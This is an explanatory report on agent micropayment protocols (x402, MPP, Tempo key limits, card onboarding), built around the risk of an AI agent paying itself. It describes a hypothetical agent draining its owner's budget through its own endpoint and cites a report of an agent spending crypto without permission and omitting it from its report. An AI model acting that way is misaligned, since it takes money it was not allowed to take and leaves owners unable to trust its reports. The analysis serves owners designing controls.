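# Machine-to-machine micropayments and the agent that can pay itself

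## Merchant accounts, stablecoins and the agent that pays itself

Machine-to-machine micropayments are payments of a few cents or less that one computer program makes to another, usually for a single item of data, a web search or a little computing time. The buyer is often an AI agent, which is AI software that carries out tasks, including purchases, without a person approving each step. The seller runs an endpoint, a web address that answers requests from software, and requires payment before it answers. Several companies have published protocols for such payments since 2025. The best known is x402, from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase.

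A seller on x402 needs a wallet address, a public identifier that can receive digital tokens, but not an account with a bank or a card company. This suits a programmer who has a weather feed to sell, but it could also let an agent pay itself. Suppose a company gives an agent fifty dollars to buy market data. If the agent can put software on the web, it can set up its own paid endpoint and buy from it until the fifty dollars are at an address it controls. Every payment would be within the budget, and the company's records would show purchases of data.

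An owner cannot assume that an agent will behave well with money. Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* that an OpenAI research agent spent test cryptocurrency without permission and left the spending out of its report.

Some writers want agents to have money of their own. *The Agent Economy* (2026) describes agents that earn revenue, rent computing time with it and hire other agents, and counts this "self-sustenance" as a benefit of blockchain payments. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, is more skeptical. It argues that a wallet does not make an AI system more intelligent, and that whoever administers the servers can still switch the agent off. The survey is probably right, which limits what an agent could do with the fifty dollars, but the company has lost the money either way.

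### How a card payment reaches a seller

With a payment card, the hard part for the agent would be getting paid. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates US national banks, gives the fullest public explanation in *Merchant Processing* (2014), its handbook for examiners.

A Visa or MasterCard payment involves four parties: the cardholder, the bank that issued the card, the merchant, and the acquirer, a second bank that has a contract with the merchant. When the cardholder pays, the card details go to the acquirer, or to a processor that handles its messages, and then through the card network to the issuing bank, which approves or declines the payment. The issuing bank later pays through the network, and the acquirer passes the proceeds to the merchant. A merchant account is the merchant's arrangement with the acquirer, and a merchant needs one to take cards. Many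 small merchants get theirs through a payment service provider, which contracts with the acquirer and signs up merchants under that contract.

Acquirers have a financial reason to be selective about merchants. A credit card customer has 60 days from receiving the statement to dispute a charge, and if the customer wins, the merchant must return the money (a "charge-back"). If the merchant has gone bankrupt or vanished, the acquirer pays instead, and this risk can last 180 days. So before a seller takes its first card payment, the acquirer carries out identity, business and risk checks, known as merchant onboarding. The payer's side can also learn something from each check.

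| Onboarding check | What it tells the payer's side |
|---|---|
| Tax or Social Security number of the business or its principal owners | A nameable person or firm stands behind the seller |
| Merchant category code, the card network's label for a line of business | What the seller claims to sell |
| On-site inspection or other verification | The business exists outside its application form |
| Credit reports, financial statements, bank and trade references | The seller can probably afford a refund |
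| Recent statements from the seller's previous processor | Whether earlier customers often disputed their charges |
| US sanctions list | The US government has not blacklisted the seller |
| MATCH, the card industry's list of merchants whose contracts acquirers ended for cause | No earlier acquirer has reported the seller for fraud, laundering or heavy charge-backs |

The payer never sees this file. They see only that the card works at this shop, which implies that some bank reviewed the seller and will cover certain losses. The depth of that review varies, because the OCC accepts a limited review for low-risk or low-volume merchants. The FDIC, the agency that insures US bank deposits, expects banks to have criteria both for accepting merchants and for reviewing them periodically.

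The checks in the table don't cover whether the seller and a future buyer are the same person, so protection against that is less direct. An agent has no tax number or credit history, so a person or company would have to apply on its behalf, and that name would stay on file. After approval, the acquirer runs exception reports, which flag merchants whose sales depart from the expected pattern. The triggers the OCC suggests include repeated purchases of the same amount and repeated use of the same card number. An agent that spent a card budget at its own shop in equal instalments would set off both, and the acquirer's contract should allow it to hold the money while the payments are investigated.

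### Addresses, stablecoins and network fees

A blockchain is a ledger of transactions shared by many computers. It groups transactions into blocks and links each block cryptographically to the one before, so that altering an old entry would be detectable. To transact on it, a person or program needs a private key, which is a very large secret number that wallet software picks at random, and a public address, which the software calculates from the key. No one has to approve a new address, so a program can create as many as it needs, each in a fraction of a second.

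Spending requires a signature. The holder's software combines the private key with a message such as "move one cent from this address to that one" and produces a code that any computer on the network can check without learning the key. A valid signature shows that someone who had the key approved exactly that transfer, but it doesn't show who they were or why they approved it.

These payments usually use a stablecoin, a digital token meant to hold the value of a currency. The main one used for them is USDC, which Circle issues and which is meant to stay worth one US dollar. Such a token is an entry in a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain. The USDC contract records how many units belong to each address, so paying someone a cent means lowering the payer's balance and raising the recipient's.

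*Towards Multi-Agent Economies* (Vaziry, Rodriguez Garzon and Küpper, 2025) explains that public blockchains charge transaction fees to deter spam and to compensate the operators of the network's computers. Ethereum, the best-known blockchain for smart contracts, measures these fees in units called "gas". On some networks the fees exceed what a bank or card company would charge, and on others they are far lower, which makes very small payments practical. A traditional wallet also has to hold the network's own currency to pay the fees, so an address with a thousand dollars in USDC and nothing else could be unable to send it. One remedy is for the payer to sign the transfer and let another party submit it and pay the fee. In x402, the facilitator does this.

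x402 payments have no equivalent of a charge-back. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) notes that an agent can revise its answer after a payment has settled on the blockchain, but this does not reverse the transfer. A blockchain address alone also provides none of the information in the table above.

### Why cards cannot carry a one-cent sale

*The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) gives the standard US online rate of the card processor Stripe as 2.9% of the sale plus 30 cents. At that rate, a seller pays about 30 cents in fees on a one-cent sale and loses money on any sale under roughly 31 cents. The fee falls below a tenth of the price only when the sale exceeds about $4.23. The card networks' own charges can also be fixed amounts. Visa's US schedule lists a flat 30 cents for certain supermarket debit payments, which leaves one cent of a 31-cent purchase. The money then commonly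 takes one to three business days to arrive.

Prices on the agent side are far below that floor. Some of the simulated sellers in Chen and colleagues' tests charged a tenth of a cent for a sheet of company data. A seller could spread the fixed fee over many requests by billing for them together, but then buyer and seller need an account with each other and one of them has to extend credit.

The fee is a poor safeguard against an agent paying itself, though. Sending the fifty dollars from the opening example through Stripe a cent at a time would cost about $1,500 in fees, but sending it in a single payment would cost $1.75. The main obstacle on the card side is the onboarding file.

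### Code 402 and the micropayment schemes that failed

In March 1994 someone on a mailing list for web developers asked whether HTTP, the protocol that browsers and servers use to exchange pages, could support fees for documents. Raggett (1994), then at Hewlett-Packard, said it could. The server would reply with code 402, "Payment Required" (a numbered reply like 404, "Not Found"), and a list of acceptable charging schemes. The client would then try again with a "ChargeTo" header naming one of them. He added that this still needed "a suitable authorization scheme", which took decades to arrive. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, later told Melvin Carvalho, a participant in web standards work, that he had "scribbled down" the code so that the web could hold both paid and unpaid content. He said he had thought it quite important, or he would not have placed it ahead of 403.

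Tews (2026) writes in *402 "Payment Required"* that the code entered the web specification in 1997 as a placeholder for a payment layer that never came. The specification still only reserves it for future use. According to *402 Payment Required* on MDN, a common reference for web developers, no browser supports the code and servers that send it use no standard format. MDN's example is a reply to a payment with an expired card, which is quite different from Raggett's idea.

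Meanwhile, companies tried to build the missing payment layer themselves. Digital Equipment Corporation's Millicent, presented in 1995, was designed for payments from a tenth of a cent to five dollars. Carnegie Mellon University's NetBill drew small charges from prepaid accounts. IBM had a micropayments division, and the start-up iPIN added purchases to the customer's internet bill. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, drafted markup for pay-per-click links and then dropped the work. None of these efforts caught on. One reason was that each payment cost too much to handle. Another was surely that customers had to stop and decide whether a page was worth two cents before reading it. The Dutch news service Blendle, which sold single articles, had similar trouble much later and announced a move to subscriptions in 2019.

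Software can make that sort of decision all day, which is one reason the idea has come back, but the decisions cost money. In Chen and colleagues' research tasks, the model Claude Fable 5.2 spent an average of less than a cent per question on data and $2.20 on its own computation.

Attempts to revive code 402 began before the current wave of agents. HTTP-Payments, a draft filed with the IETF (2017), the body that maintains internet standards, would have put a standardised payment request in the headers of a 402 reply. It expired without becoming a standard. L402, short for Lightning HTTP 402, went further and is still in use. It relies on the Lightning Network, a system built on Bitcoin in which two parties open a payment channel, make many instant transfers inside it and record only the final balance on the Bitcoin blockchain. Each payment therefore avoids the network fee. An L402 server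 answers an unpaid request with a 402 reply containing a Lightning invoice and a macaroon, a credential similar to a web cookie but with conditions written into it, such as an expiry date. The client pays the invoice and sends the macaroon with proof of payment.

Vaziry and colleagues consider L402 more specialised than x402 because it ties buyer and seller to Bitcoin and Lightning, whereas x402 lets the seller choose the token and blockchain. L402 grants access through a macaroon, whose conditions the server can set in fine detail, while in x402 the signed payment itself grants access.

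### What counts as self-payment

The simplest case is a same-address payment, in which one wallet address is both payer and payee. Anyone reading the ledger can spot it. But new addresses are free, so a definition limited to this case would exclude nearly everything of interest. Self-payment therefore means a payment whose payer and payee have the same controller, whatever addresses they use. A self-controlled endpoint is one whose receiving wallet belongs to the party making the payment. In the opening example, the agent controls the payment in that it decides to make it, but the money still belongs to the company.

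The ledger does not record who controls an address. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (2026), a study of x402 payment records, distinguishes between the payer, who signs; the facilitator, whose address appears as the transaction's sender; and the operator, who may run many paying and receiving wallets at once. A single address can also represent many sellers. In Chen and colleagues' payment tests, all the simulated sellers, honest and dishonest, shared one receiving wallet.

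Self-payment is not always theft. A developer who buys once from their own new endpoint to test it is paying themselves, and so is a company whose research department pays its data department. Self-payment becomes a problem when an agent is given money for a purpose and defeats that purpose at the owner's expense. *SoK: Blockchain Agent-to-Agent Payments* (2026) distinguishes the intent behind a payment, its authorisation, its execution and the service it buys, and warns that giving an agent the power to pay does not by itself keep these four consistent. In the fifty-dollar example, the authorisation was valid, the payment executed correctly, and the endpoint may even have returned some data. But the payment did not serve its intended purpose, and intent is the only one of the four that the ledger does not record.

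Whether an agent could pay itself depends on how hard it is to become a payee and on what limits the payer faces, whoever the payee is. Card networks require a named applicant, while a blockchain requires only a random number to generate an address, though a protocol, a facilitator or a directory of sellers may restore some of the checks. The main limits on the payer are a budget, which caps the amount, and an allowlist, which names the only payees the agent may use.

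An agent can stay within these limits and still leave its owner worse off. In one of Chen and colleagues' tasks, two models each had $0.024 to spend on company data, and a seller asked both to pay again for a sheet they had already bought. Claude Opus 5.5 refused, bought the sheet elsewhere for a cent and passed, having spent $0.022 in total. Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid again and failed, though it spent only $0.013. The tests used tiny sums and one run per task, and BlockRun, the company behind them, sells the gateway they ran on. The model rankings therefore deserve some caution, but the spending figures for this task don't depend on them.

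A cap on each payment is even less effective against a series of payments. When the internet company Cloudflare announced wallets for agents in August 2026, InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026) pointed out that the spending controls applied only to single payments, leaving application developers to control sequences of them. An agent paying itself a cent at a time would make many payments, none of which would look unusual on its own.

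## x402: how a web server charges for one request

x402 is a protocol for the messages that a buyer's program and a web server exchange when the server requires payment before it answers. It revives Raggett's plan for code 402 and adds what he lacked, a standard way for the buyer to authorise the payment. Reppel, Caspers and colleagues (2025) set out the design in *x402*, a whitepaper from Coinbase's developer division dated 6 May 2025, and the protocol launched the same month. Reppel, Roscoe and Nickerson (2025) announced the current version in *Introducing x402 V2* that December, after two weeks of public comment. By their count, x402 had already carried more than 100 million payments.

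Coinbase has since handed the protocol over. The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts Linux and other open-source projects, announced on 14 July 2026 that a new x402 Foundation with 40 members was running it. The members include Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Stripe, Google, Cloudflare and Circle, so the card companies now belong to the body that runs a system without their checks on sellers. According to the Linux Foundation's *The x402 Foundation*, the new foundation manages business governance and funding, and anyone may contribute to the technical work. The protocol is still at version 2, but its software libraries change far more often. Socket's *@x402/evm* listing gives 2.24.0 as the latest release of the library for Ethereum-type blockchains.

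### The seller's terms

The x402 specification works through a purchase of market data for 0.01 USDC, or one cent. The client, meaning the buyer's program, first requests a web address such as api.example.com/premium-data without paying. The server replies with code 402 and a header named PAYMENT-REQUIRED. (A header is a labelled line that accompanies a web request or reply.) This one contains the seller's terms, in encoded form:

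| Field | Value in the example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| scheme | exact | How the seller charges, here a fixed price |
| network | eip155:84532 | The blockchain, here the test version of Base |
| asset | 0x036C…CF7e | The address of the token's contract, here test USDC |
| amount | 10000 | The price in the token's smallest units |
| payTo | 0x2096…287C | The wallet address that will receive the money |
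| maxTimeoutSeconds | 60 | The time allowed for completing the payment |

One USDC is a million units, so 10,000 units make one cent. Base is a blockchain that Coinbase launched, and tokens on its test version have no value. A real sale on Base would use the network code eip155:8453.

A server can offer several sets of terms in the same reply. The example server in x402's *Exact* sells weather data for a tenth of a cent on either Base or Solana, another blockchain, and the client chooses whichever it can pay on.

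The payTo address can also change from one request to the next. Reppel, Roscoe and Nickerson presented this as a feature for marketplaces, which need to send buyers' money to different sellers. But an owner who knows an endpoint's web address doesn't necessarily know which wallet will receive the money. An agent can therefore comply with a list of approved sites while violating a list of approved wallets, or the reverse.

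### The buyer's signature

The client now has to approve a transfer to the payTo address. For USDC on Ethereum-type blockchains, it does this with EIP-3009, a standard for token contracts. The payer signs a message that someone else submits, so the payer doesn't pay the network fee.

The authorisation message in *ERC-3009*, also called EIP-3009, has six fields. The from and to fields hold the payer's and payee's addresses, and value holds the amount. validAfter and validBefore set when the authorisation starts and stops being valid, and are 65 seconds apart in the x402 specification's example. The last field is a nonce, a random 32-byte number that the token contract will accept from that payer only once.

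The wallet software condenses these fields with a hash function, which turns any data into a short code that changes if the data changes. It does so twice, and the second time it mixes in a "domain separator", a code that identifies the token contract and the blockchain:

digest = H(0x1901 ‖ domain separator ‖ H(message type, from, to, value, validAfter, validBefore, nonce))

Here H is the hash function, ‖ means joining the pieces end to end, and 0x1901 is a fixed prefix. The payer signs the digest with a private key. If anyone changes the recipient or the amount, or presents the message on a different blockchain, the digest changes and the signature is no longer valid. So under x402's *Scheme*, the newer rules for fixed-price payments, the facilitator can submit the transfer but cannot redirect it or raise the price.

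The random nonce suits software that makes several purchases at once. Ordinary Ethereum transactions carry consecutive numbers, and the same system was considered for signed transfers. Under that system, if a payer signed transfers 3, 4 and 5 and the network processed them in the order 4, 5, 3, only number 3 would succeed. With random nonces, an agent can sign a dozen payments together and the network can process them in any order.

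None of the six signed fields describes the purchase. The data's URL accompanies the signed message, but the signature doesn't cover it and the token contract never receives it. Someone who later reads the blockchain can see that one address paid another a cent, but would need the buyer's or seller's logs to find out what for.

The client then repeats its request with a PAYMENT-SIGNATURE header containing the chosen terms, the six fields and the signature. Version 1 of the protocol called this header X-PAYMENT and put the seller's terms in the body of the 402 reply. It also used the name X-PAYMENT-RESPONSE for the header with the server's final receipt, which is now PAYMENT-RESPONSE. According to the x402 project's outline of the flow, a client that already knows the terms can skip the unpaid request and pay straight away.

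Coinbase offers buyers a managed wallet that signs payments on the application's behalf, so the private key never reaches the application or its agent. This makes the key harder to steal, but the wallet will still sign a payment to the agent's own endpoint unless a rule about payees or amounts prevents it.

### Verification, settlement and delivery

The server could check the signature itself, but it usually has a facilitator do it. The server first sends a "verify" call with the client's payment message and its own copy of the terms. This call moves no money. The facilitator replies that the payment is valid or gives a reason for rejecting it, such as insufficient funds.

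To collect the money, the server makes a "settle" call with the same contents. The facilitator submits the signed message to the token contract in a blockchain transaction and pays the network fee. In the code published with ERC-3009, the contract itself then checks that the current time is inside the permitted window, that the payer has not used this nonce before, and that the signature belongs to the from address. If all three hold, the contract marks the nonce as used and moves the 10,000 units. Coinbase aims to complete 95% of settlements on Base within 900 milliseconds.

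The server finally sends the market data with a PAYMENT-RESPONSE header, which gives the transaction's identifier, the network and the payer's address. A server can wait for settlement to be sure of payment, or send the data right after verification, which is faster but risks the buyer emptying the wallet before settlement.

If a transaction has been sent but the network has not yet confirmed it, the facilitator reports the settlement as pending, and Coinbase warns sellers not to respond by asking the buyer to pay again. Submitting the first authorisation twice would be harmless, because the contract rejects a used nonce, but a second payment request leads to a new authorisation with a new nonce, so the buyer could pay twice. For the same reason, the nonce gives no protection against a seller like the one in Chen and colleagues' tests, which asked for a second payment for the same company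 data.

### What the facilitator compares

The specification gives the facilitator six checks for a fixed-price payment on an Ethereum-type blockchain:

| The facilitator examines | It compares this with |
|---|---|
| The signature | The from address, whose key must have signed the message |
| The payer's token balance | The amount of the transfer |
| The signed value | The seller's price, which it must equal or exceed |
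| validAfter and validBefore | The current time |
| The signed recipient, the token and the blockchain | The seller's payTo, asset and network |
| The transfer as a whole | A trial run of the transaction, which must succeed |

x402's *Exact Scheme*, an older text, lists seven checks, including one for a used nonce, while the project's newer rules list five. The difference matters little because a used nonce would make the trial run fail anyway. On Solana, the signed amount must equal the price exactly.

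All these checks show whether the buyer has validly agreed to the seller's terms, but not whether the terms were sensible or who wrote them. For example, the specification's error code for a recipient mismatch means only that the signed recipient differs from the payTo address in the seller's terms. When an agent pays an endpoint it controls, it wrote those terms itself, so the two addresses would match.

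None of the six checks compares the payer with the payee. A payment with the same address in the from and to fields would pass all six, and the published ERC-3009 code has no rule against it either. A particular facilitator or token contract could add one, but it would catch only the crudest self-payments, because a payer can easily create a second address.

The Solana rules do restrict who may be a party to the payment, but only to protect the facilitator. The facilitator must make sure that its own fee-paying account is not the source of the transfer and does not appear among the accounts involved. Otherwise, a malicious client might get the facilitator to sign away its own money.

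### What a seller needs

The seller needs a web server that buyers can reach and a wallet address that can receive the token on the chosen blockchain. In the example code of *Exact*, the server's owner sets the scheme, price, network, payTo address and the web address of a facilitator. The x402 project aims for sellers to add only one line of code to their servers. The facilitator submits the transaction, so a seller using this method needs no coins for network fees. The server needs no private key because it only names the receiving address.

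Some services around the protocol have additional requirements. Coinbase's facilitator requires an API key, which identifies the seller's application, and screens both payer and recipient against US sanctions lists. But Coinbase notes that anyone may operate a facilitator, and the specification allows a server to host the verify and settle functions itself. A seller who does that pays the network fees but doesn't need an account with any payment company.

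The core protocol therefore includes none of the checks in the card industry's onboarding file. A seller can start trading as soon as its server is running, and so could an agent with permission to put software on the web.

The money goes directly to the payTo address. To turn USDC into dollars in a bank account, the seller needs a separate service, which may ask who they are. But an agent would not need dollars to benefit, because it could spend the USDC at other x402 endpoints.

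### What the messages leave out

The seller's terms must include a web address and a wallet address, but neither has to lead to a named person or company. The seller can also add a description. The specification's catalogue format has room for a provider's name, but the name's reliability depends on what checks, if any, the catalogue's operator makes.

The protocol also doesn't verify delivery. The PAYMENT-RESPONSE header confirms that the transfer succeeded but contains no information about the data. A seller can declare the reply's file format in advance, but no one checks that the reply contains what the buyer wanted, so an endpoint could collect the payment and return an empty page.

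The project has an optional extension for this, in which the server signs its offer and later a receipt. x402 documentation suggests these records for auditing, disputes or a seller's reputation. They would help a buyer show that an independent seller had promised one thing and supplied another. They would be much less useful to an owner whose agent runs the endpoint, because the agent could sign both documents itself. Coinbase's software does not turn the extension on by default.

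The specification also excludes budgets, which it leaves to the buyer's software. Coinbase's client for buyers lets an owner cap each payment, cap total spending over a rolling period, and restrict the networks, tokens and payees the agent may use. The client sets money aside before it sends a payment, and if it can't determine whether the payment went through, it continues to count the money as spent. These controls exist only in the TypeScript version, so a developer working in Python has to find or write an alternative.

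How much such a client protects the owner depends on where it runs. If the agent can change the client's settings, or reach the same wallet through another program, it can get around the cap. It can get around the list of allowed payees in the same ways, but when the list is enforced, it guards against self-payment more directly than a cap does, because an address the agent had just created would not be on it.

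### Three ways of charging

The one-cent payment in the specification's example is an "exact" payment, in which the seller names a price and the buyer signs for that amount. This works when the seller knows the cost before doing the work, as with a file or a weather report, but it is awkward for a service like text generation, where the cost depends on how much the language model writes. *Exact Scheme* attributes the problem to EIP-3009, which requires the signed message to include the final amount.

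The "upto" scheme replaces the fixed price with a maximum. It uses Permit2, a contract from the cryptocurrency exchange Uniswap that can move a holder's tokens on signed instructions. The buyer must first give Permit2 a one-time approval, and may have to pay a network fee to do so. The buyer then signs a maximum for each request, and the server charges for the work actually done. In the example from Base, the buyer authorises up to $0.10, and the seller charges $0.04 because the request uses only that much service. According to the documentation for Polygon, another blockchain, an authorisation that the seller never uses expires at its deadline.

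The seller measures the usage, and the buyer's signature only limits the charge to a ceiling. An honest seller would risk its reputation by overcharging, but an agent selling to itself could charge the full ten cents every time, so the owner should treat the ceiling as the price.

Batch settlement is for a buyer who makes many small purchases from one seller. Whiteside, Roscoe and colleagues (2026) announced it in *Introducing x402 Batch Settlement* on 11 May. They argued that an agent that settles on the blockchain at every step pays overhead in proportion to the length of its task. They use a payment channel like those of the Lightning Network, except that money flows only from buyer to seller.

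Suppose each weather request costs one cent. Under x402's *Batch Settlement*, the buyer first deposits money in an escrow contract, a program on the blockchain that holds the money until one side proves a right to it. The default deposit is five times the request price, or five cents here. With each request, the client sends a voucher, a signed statement of the total the seller may claim so far. The first voucher is for one cent, the second for two and the third for three. Each total includes the earlier ones, so the seller needs to keep only the latest voucher. The server checks the signature, which takes almost no time, and answers without waiting for the blockchain.

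The seller collects later. In the documentation's example settings, its software claims the latest vouchers from up to 100 channels in one transaction every minute, and moves the claimed money to the seller's wallet every five minutes. Once an hour it refunds the unspent deposits of inactive buyers. A buyer can also withdraw unclaimed money without the seller's cooperation, but only after a delay (one day in the example) that gives the seller time to present its last voucher.

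With this arrangement, neither side has to extend credit, as one must when many card purchases are billed together. The deposit protects the seller from a buyer who cannot pay, and the vouchers limit what the seller can take. But the escrow contract has no record of whether the server answered any of the requests, so it does not protect a buyer who receives bad data.

With batching, the agent commits the money for several requests when it makes the deposit, so the owner's spending cap has to limit the deposit as well as the price of each request. The x402 software has a setting for this, and the documentation's example limits a deposit to one dollar. The blockchain shows the deposit, the claims and the final transfer, but not the separate requests, so the public record is less informative than it is for exact payments.

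Coinbase withdrew support for the scheme from its toolkit for sellers after finding that the toolkit never ran the steps that pay the seller. A seller could have accepted vouchers and received no money. Coinbase's tools for buyers still support the scheme.

### Why a settled payment is final

A buyer has some protection before settlement. The authorisation expires, within about a minute in the specification's example, and ERC-3009 describes an optional function that lets the buyer cancel an unused authorisation by signing its nonce. Once the contract has accepted the nonce, the buyer can no longer cancel. The tokens then belong to the receiving address, and moving them again requires a signature from whoever holds its key.

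Coinbase says `exact` and `upto` payments are irreversible after settlement. To give a refund, the seller sends a new transfer to the payer's address. If the seller refuses or can't be reached, neither the server nor the facilitator has promised to reimburse the buyer.

Acquirers investigate card merchants because they may have to cover chargebacks themselves. x402 gives buyers no right to dispute a payment, so it also removes that liability. A facilitator that submits a payment to a worthless endpoint loses nothing when the buyer complains, so it has much less reason to find out who runs the endpoint.

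There is a decent case for making these payments final. Handling a dispute over a one-cent purchase would cost far more than a cent, and a buyer of data could read it, dispute the charge and keep the data. Coinbase presents finality as protection for sellers, but accepts that it leaves buyers responsible for choosing whom to pay, and recommends spending limits for that reason. Finality seems sensible for an honest buyer making small purchases, who can write off a bad one and go elsewhere. It is worse for a company whose agent is paying itself, because the losses come from the same source every time and may not look like losses.

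In the fifty-dollar example, the company would have nobody to file a dispute with. It could stop further payments once it noticed, but to recover the money it would need the key to the receiving wallet, or help from someone with power over the token, such as Circle.

Some newer designs restore a period in which the buyer can get money back. Circle's Refund Protocol, from 2025, adds a dispute window to USDC payments, according to Eco, a company that sells stablecoin payment services. The x402 project also has its own scheme, authCapture. *Scheme*, which sets out its rules, says that the buyer authorises a maximum, and the money either waits in escrow or goes to the seller in a form that allows a refund. The facilitator or a contract can have the power to release or refund the money.

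This could help an owner who quickly discovers that the agent has paid itself, provided that the agent does not also control the party with the power to refund. The agent would have no reason to offer refundable terms at its own endpoint, but a client pays only under the schemes its developer has set up, so an owner could set up authCapture alone. The agent could then buy only from sellers who accept authCapture, which would rule out any that offer only fixed-price exact payments.

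## The Machine Payments Protocol and Stripe: the same request with an account behind the seller

The Machine Payments Protocol (MPP) starts with the same code 402 reply as x402, but it can carry card payments as well as stablecoins, and a seller can have the money paid into a Stripe account. Stripe and Tempo Labs, which develops the Tempo payments blockchain, published the protocol on 18 March 2026, according to API Evangelist, a website about programming interfaces. Some MPP sellers have passed a review at Stripe and others are as anonymous as any x402 seller, but both kinds send buyers the same sort of request.

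### Challenge, credential and receipt

Ryan, Moxey and colleagues (2026) define the request in *The "Payment" HTTP Authentication Scheme*, a draft submitted to the IETF. Three of the five authors work at Tempo Labs and two at Stripe. IETF drafts lapse after at most six months, so the March version expired on 19 September, and the current version, from September, expires on 13 March 2027. The draft is marked "Standards Track", a status its authors want but the IETF has not granted. The HTTP-Payments draft of 2017 never got past the draft stage. The details are still changing. Between March and September, for example, the draft gained a header that lets buyers list the payment methods they accept.

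A server that requires payment replies with code 402 and a challenge. The challenge is a header containing an identifier, the site the payment covers, the payment method, the type of payment (such as a single charge) and the terms. In the draft's main example, the terms are an amount, a currency and a recipient named "acct_123", while in another example the recipient is a blockchain address. The payee can therefore be an account at a company or a wallet that anyone could have created.

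The buyer's software pays, or signs a payment, in whatever way the method requires. It then repeats the request with a credential, which contains a copy of the challenge and a proof of payment. The server must check that the copy matches the terms it issued, so the buyer can't lower the price. After a successful payment, the server returns the data and usually a receipt with four standard fields: the status, the method, the time and a reference such as a transaction identifier. MPP's introduction to the protocol describes the receipt as proof of delivery, which seems too strong because none of the four fields describes the data.

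The draft requires the buyer's software to check, before it pays, that the amount is reasonable and that the recipient, currency and time limit are as expected, but it doesn't define "expected". An agent paying its own endpoint would pass the recipient check because it expects that recipient. The check protects the owner only if it compares the recipient with the owner's list and runs where the agent can't change it.

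Ryan and colleagues also forbid servers and intermediaries from logging credentials, because a thief might be able to spend them. A company that monitors its agent's web traffic through a proxy would have to rely on the challenges and receipts instead.

### Accepting payments without Stripe

The draft leaves the movement of money to separate documents. Anyone who wants to add a payment method writes a specification covering the format of the terms, the format of the proof, and how the server verifies and settles a payment. The draft also proposes a public registry that would list payment methods and a contact for each registrant, but not sellers.

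MPP's *Frequently asked questions* lists four methods in production: stablecoins on Tempo, cards, Stripe, and Bitcoin over Lightning. A server can offer several at once, and the buyer's software picks one it supports. The same endpoint can even serve x402 buyers who make fixed-price payments. (The FAQ also claims that x402 needs a blockchain transaction for every request, which overlooks x402's batch settlement.)

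A seller doesn't need a Stripe account to use MPP. In the server code in MPP's *Sessions*, the seller specifies which token it accepts and where to store payment records, and supplies a private key for an account on Tempo. None of this requires anyone's approval, and MPP is promoted to sellers as having "zero onboarding friction". A seller who takes payments on Tempo this way is no easier to identify than an x402 seller with a new wallet, so an agent could pay itself as it could on x402.

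### Payment sessions

MPP has a payment type called a session for buyers who make many small purchases from one seller. Like x402's batch settlement, a session uses a payment channel with a deposit and vouchers. The deposit is held in a reserve on Tempo.

MPP's example is a service that charges for each token (a word or piece of a word) a language model writes. The buyer deposits 10 OUSD, a dollar stablecoin on Tempo, in a payment channel. The price is 0.000025 OUSD per token, so the deposit covers 400,000 tokens. If it runs low, the buyer can top it up without interrupting the work. When either side closes the channel, the seller collects what it has earned and the buyer gets the rest back. But the channel doesn't close by itself when the work is finished, so the buyer's money can stay tied up if its software doesn't close the channel.

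MPP's *Tempo* estimates the network cost at a tenth of a cent for each single charge, and the same amount in total for a session. Spending $50 a cent at a time would therefore cost about $5 in network fees as single charges, and a tenth of a cent in one session.

As with x402's batches, though, the blockchain gives the owner of the buying agent less detail, and the seller decides when to settle. In one example, the seller's software settles after 10 OUSD of spending, 10,000 units of use or one minute, whichever comes first. The buyer never sees this schedule. The receipts identify the channel but don't usually include a blockchain transaction.

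The buyer's software can cap the deposit, and MPP's examples set the cap at one unit of the token. Like x402's escrow contract, the reserve has no record of the service, so an agent acting as both buyer and seller in a session could sign a voucher for the whole deposit without doing any work.

### Limits on the payer's key

Tempo has a safeguard for buyers that x402's software doesn't offer. The blockchain itself can limit what a particular key may spend. As Tempo's *Account Keychain Precompile* explains, each account has a root key with full control, and the root key can authorise access keys for everyday use. An owner can attach several limits to an access key before giving it to an agent:

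| Limit | What it does |
|---|---|
| Expiry | The key stops working at a set time |
| Spending limit | Caps the amount of each token the key can spend, either once or per period |
| Allowed calls | Lists the contracts, and the functions within them, that the key may use |
| Allowed recipients | Lists the addresses that may receive a token transfer |

The network checks these limits when it processes a transaction, and a limited key cannot change its own limits or authorise another key. So, unlike the cap in x402's client for buyers, this cap would still hold if an agent rewrote all of its payment software.

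This protection depends on which key the agent has. Tempo also has admin keys, which can manage other keys and have no spending limits, so an owner who gave one to an agent would lose the protection. An ordinary access key also has no spending limit unless the owner sets one.

A spending limit caps the loss from self-payment but doesn't prevent it. Tempo's *TIP-1011*, the proposal that introduced the recurring limits, suggests using them for a subscription of 10 USDC a month. If a key like that had no list of allowed recipients, an agent could pay itself 10 USDC every month until the key expired or the owner noticed. Such a list would block the transfer.

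The lists don't cover the deposits that open sessions, however. Under TIP-1011, an owner can restrict recipients only for three token functions: two kinds of transfer, and an approval that lets another address spend the tokens. Session deposits go through the reserve instead. As the proposal is written, an owner can allow or block all sessions but can't use the list to choose which sellers the key may open them with. An owner who needs a strict list of payees should probably leave the reserve off the key's allowed calls and do without sessions.

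### How Stripe collects a payment

Stripe began accepting x402 payments for its sellers in a preview that Eco dates to 10 February 2026. The Block's *Stripe adds x402 integration for USDC agent payments on Base* reported that in this version the seller creates a PaymentIntent, Stripe's record of a payment the seller expects, and Stripe generates a deposit address for the agent to pay.

Stripe still documents this method, which it calls deposit mode. In the example in its *Deposit mode stablecoin payments*, the seller creates a PaymentIntent for $50 and asks for addresses on Base, Tempo and Solana. Stripe returns one address for each network, and the seller passes them to the buyer, who sends exactly 50 USDC to one of them. Stripe watches the blockchain for the transfer and may take a few minutes to detect it. It then checks the transfer and marks the payment as successful. The money reaches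 the seller's Stripe balance as ordinary currency.

In deposit mode, if the buyer sends the wrong amount, uses the wrong token or network, or pays after the PaymentIntent has expired, Stripe can't automatically match the money to the purchase or return it. If the seller gives a refund, Stripe sends the tokens to the wallet that paid. That should help an owner whose agent bought something useless from an honest seller, because the money would return to the wallet the owner funded.

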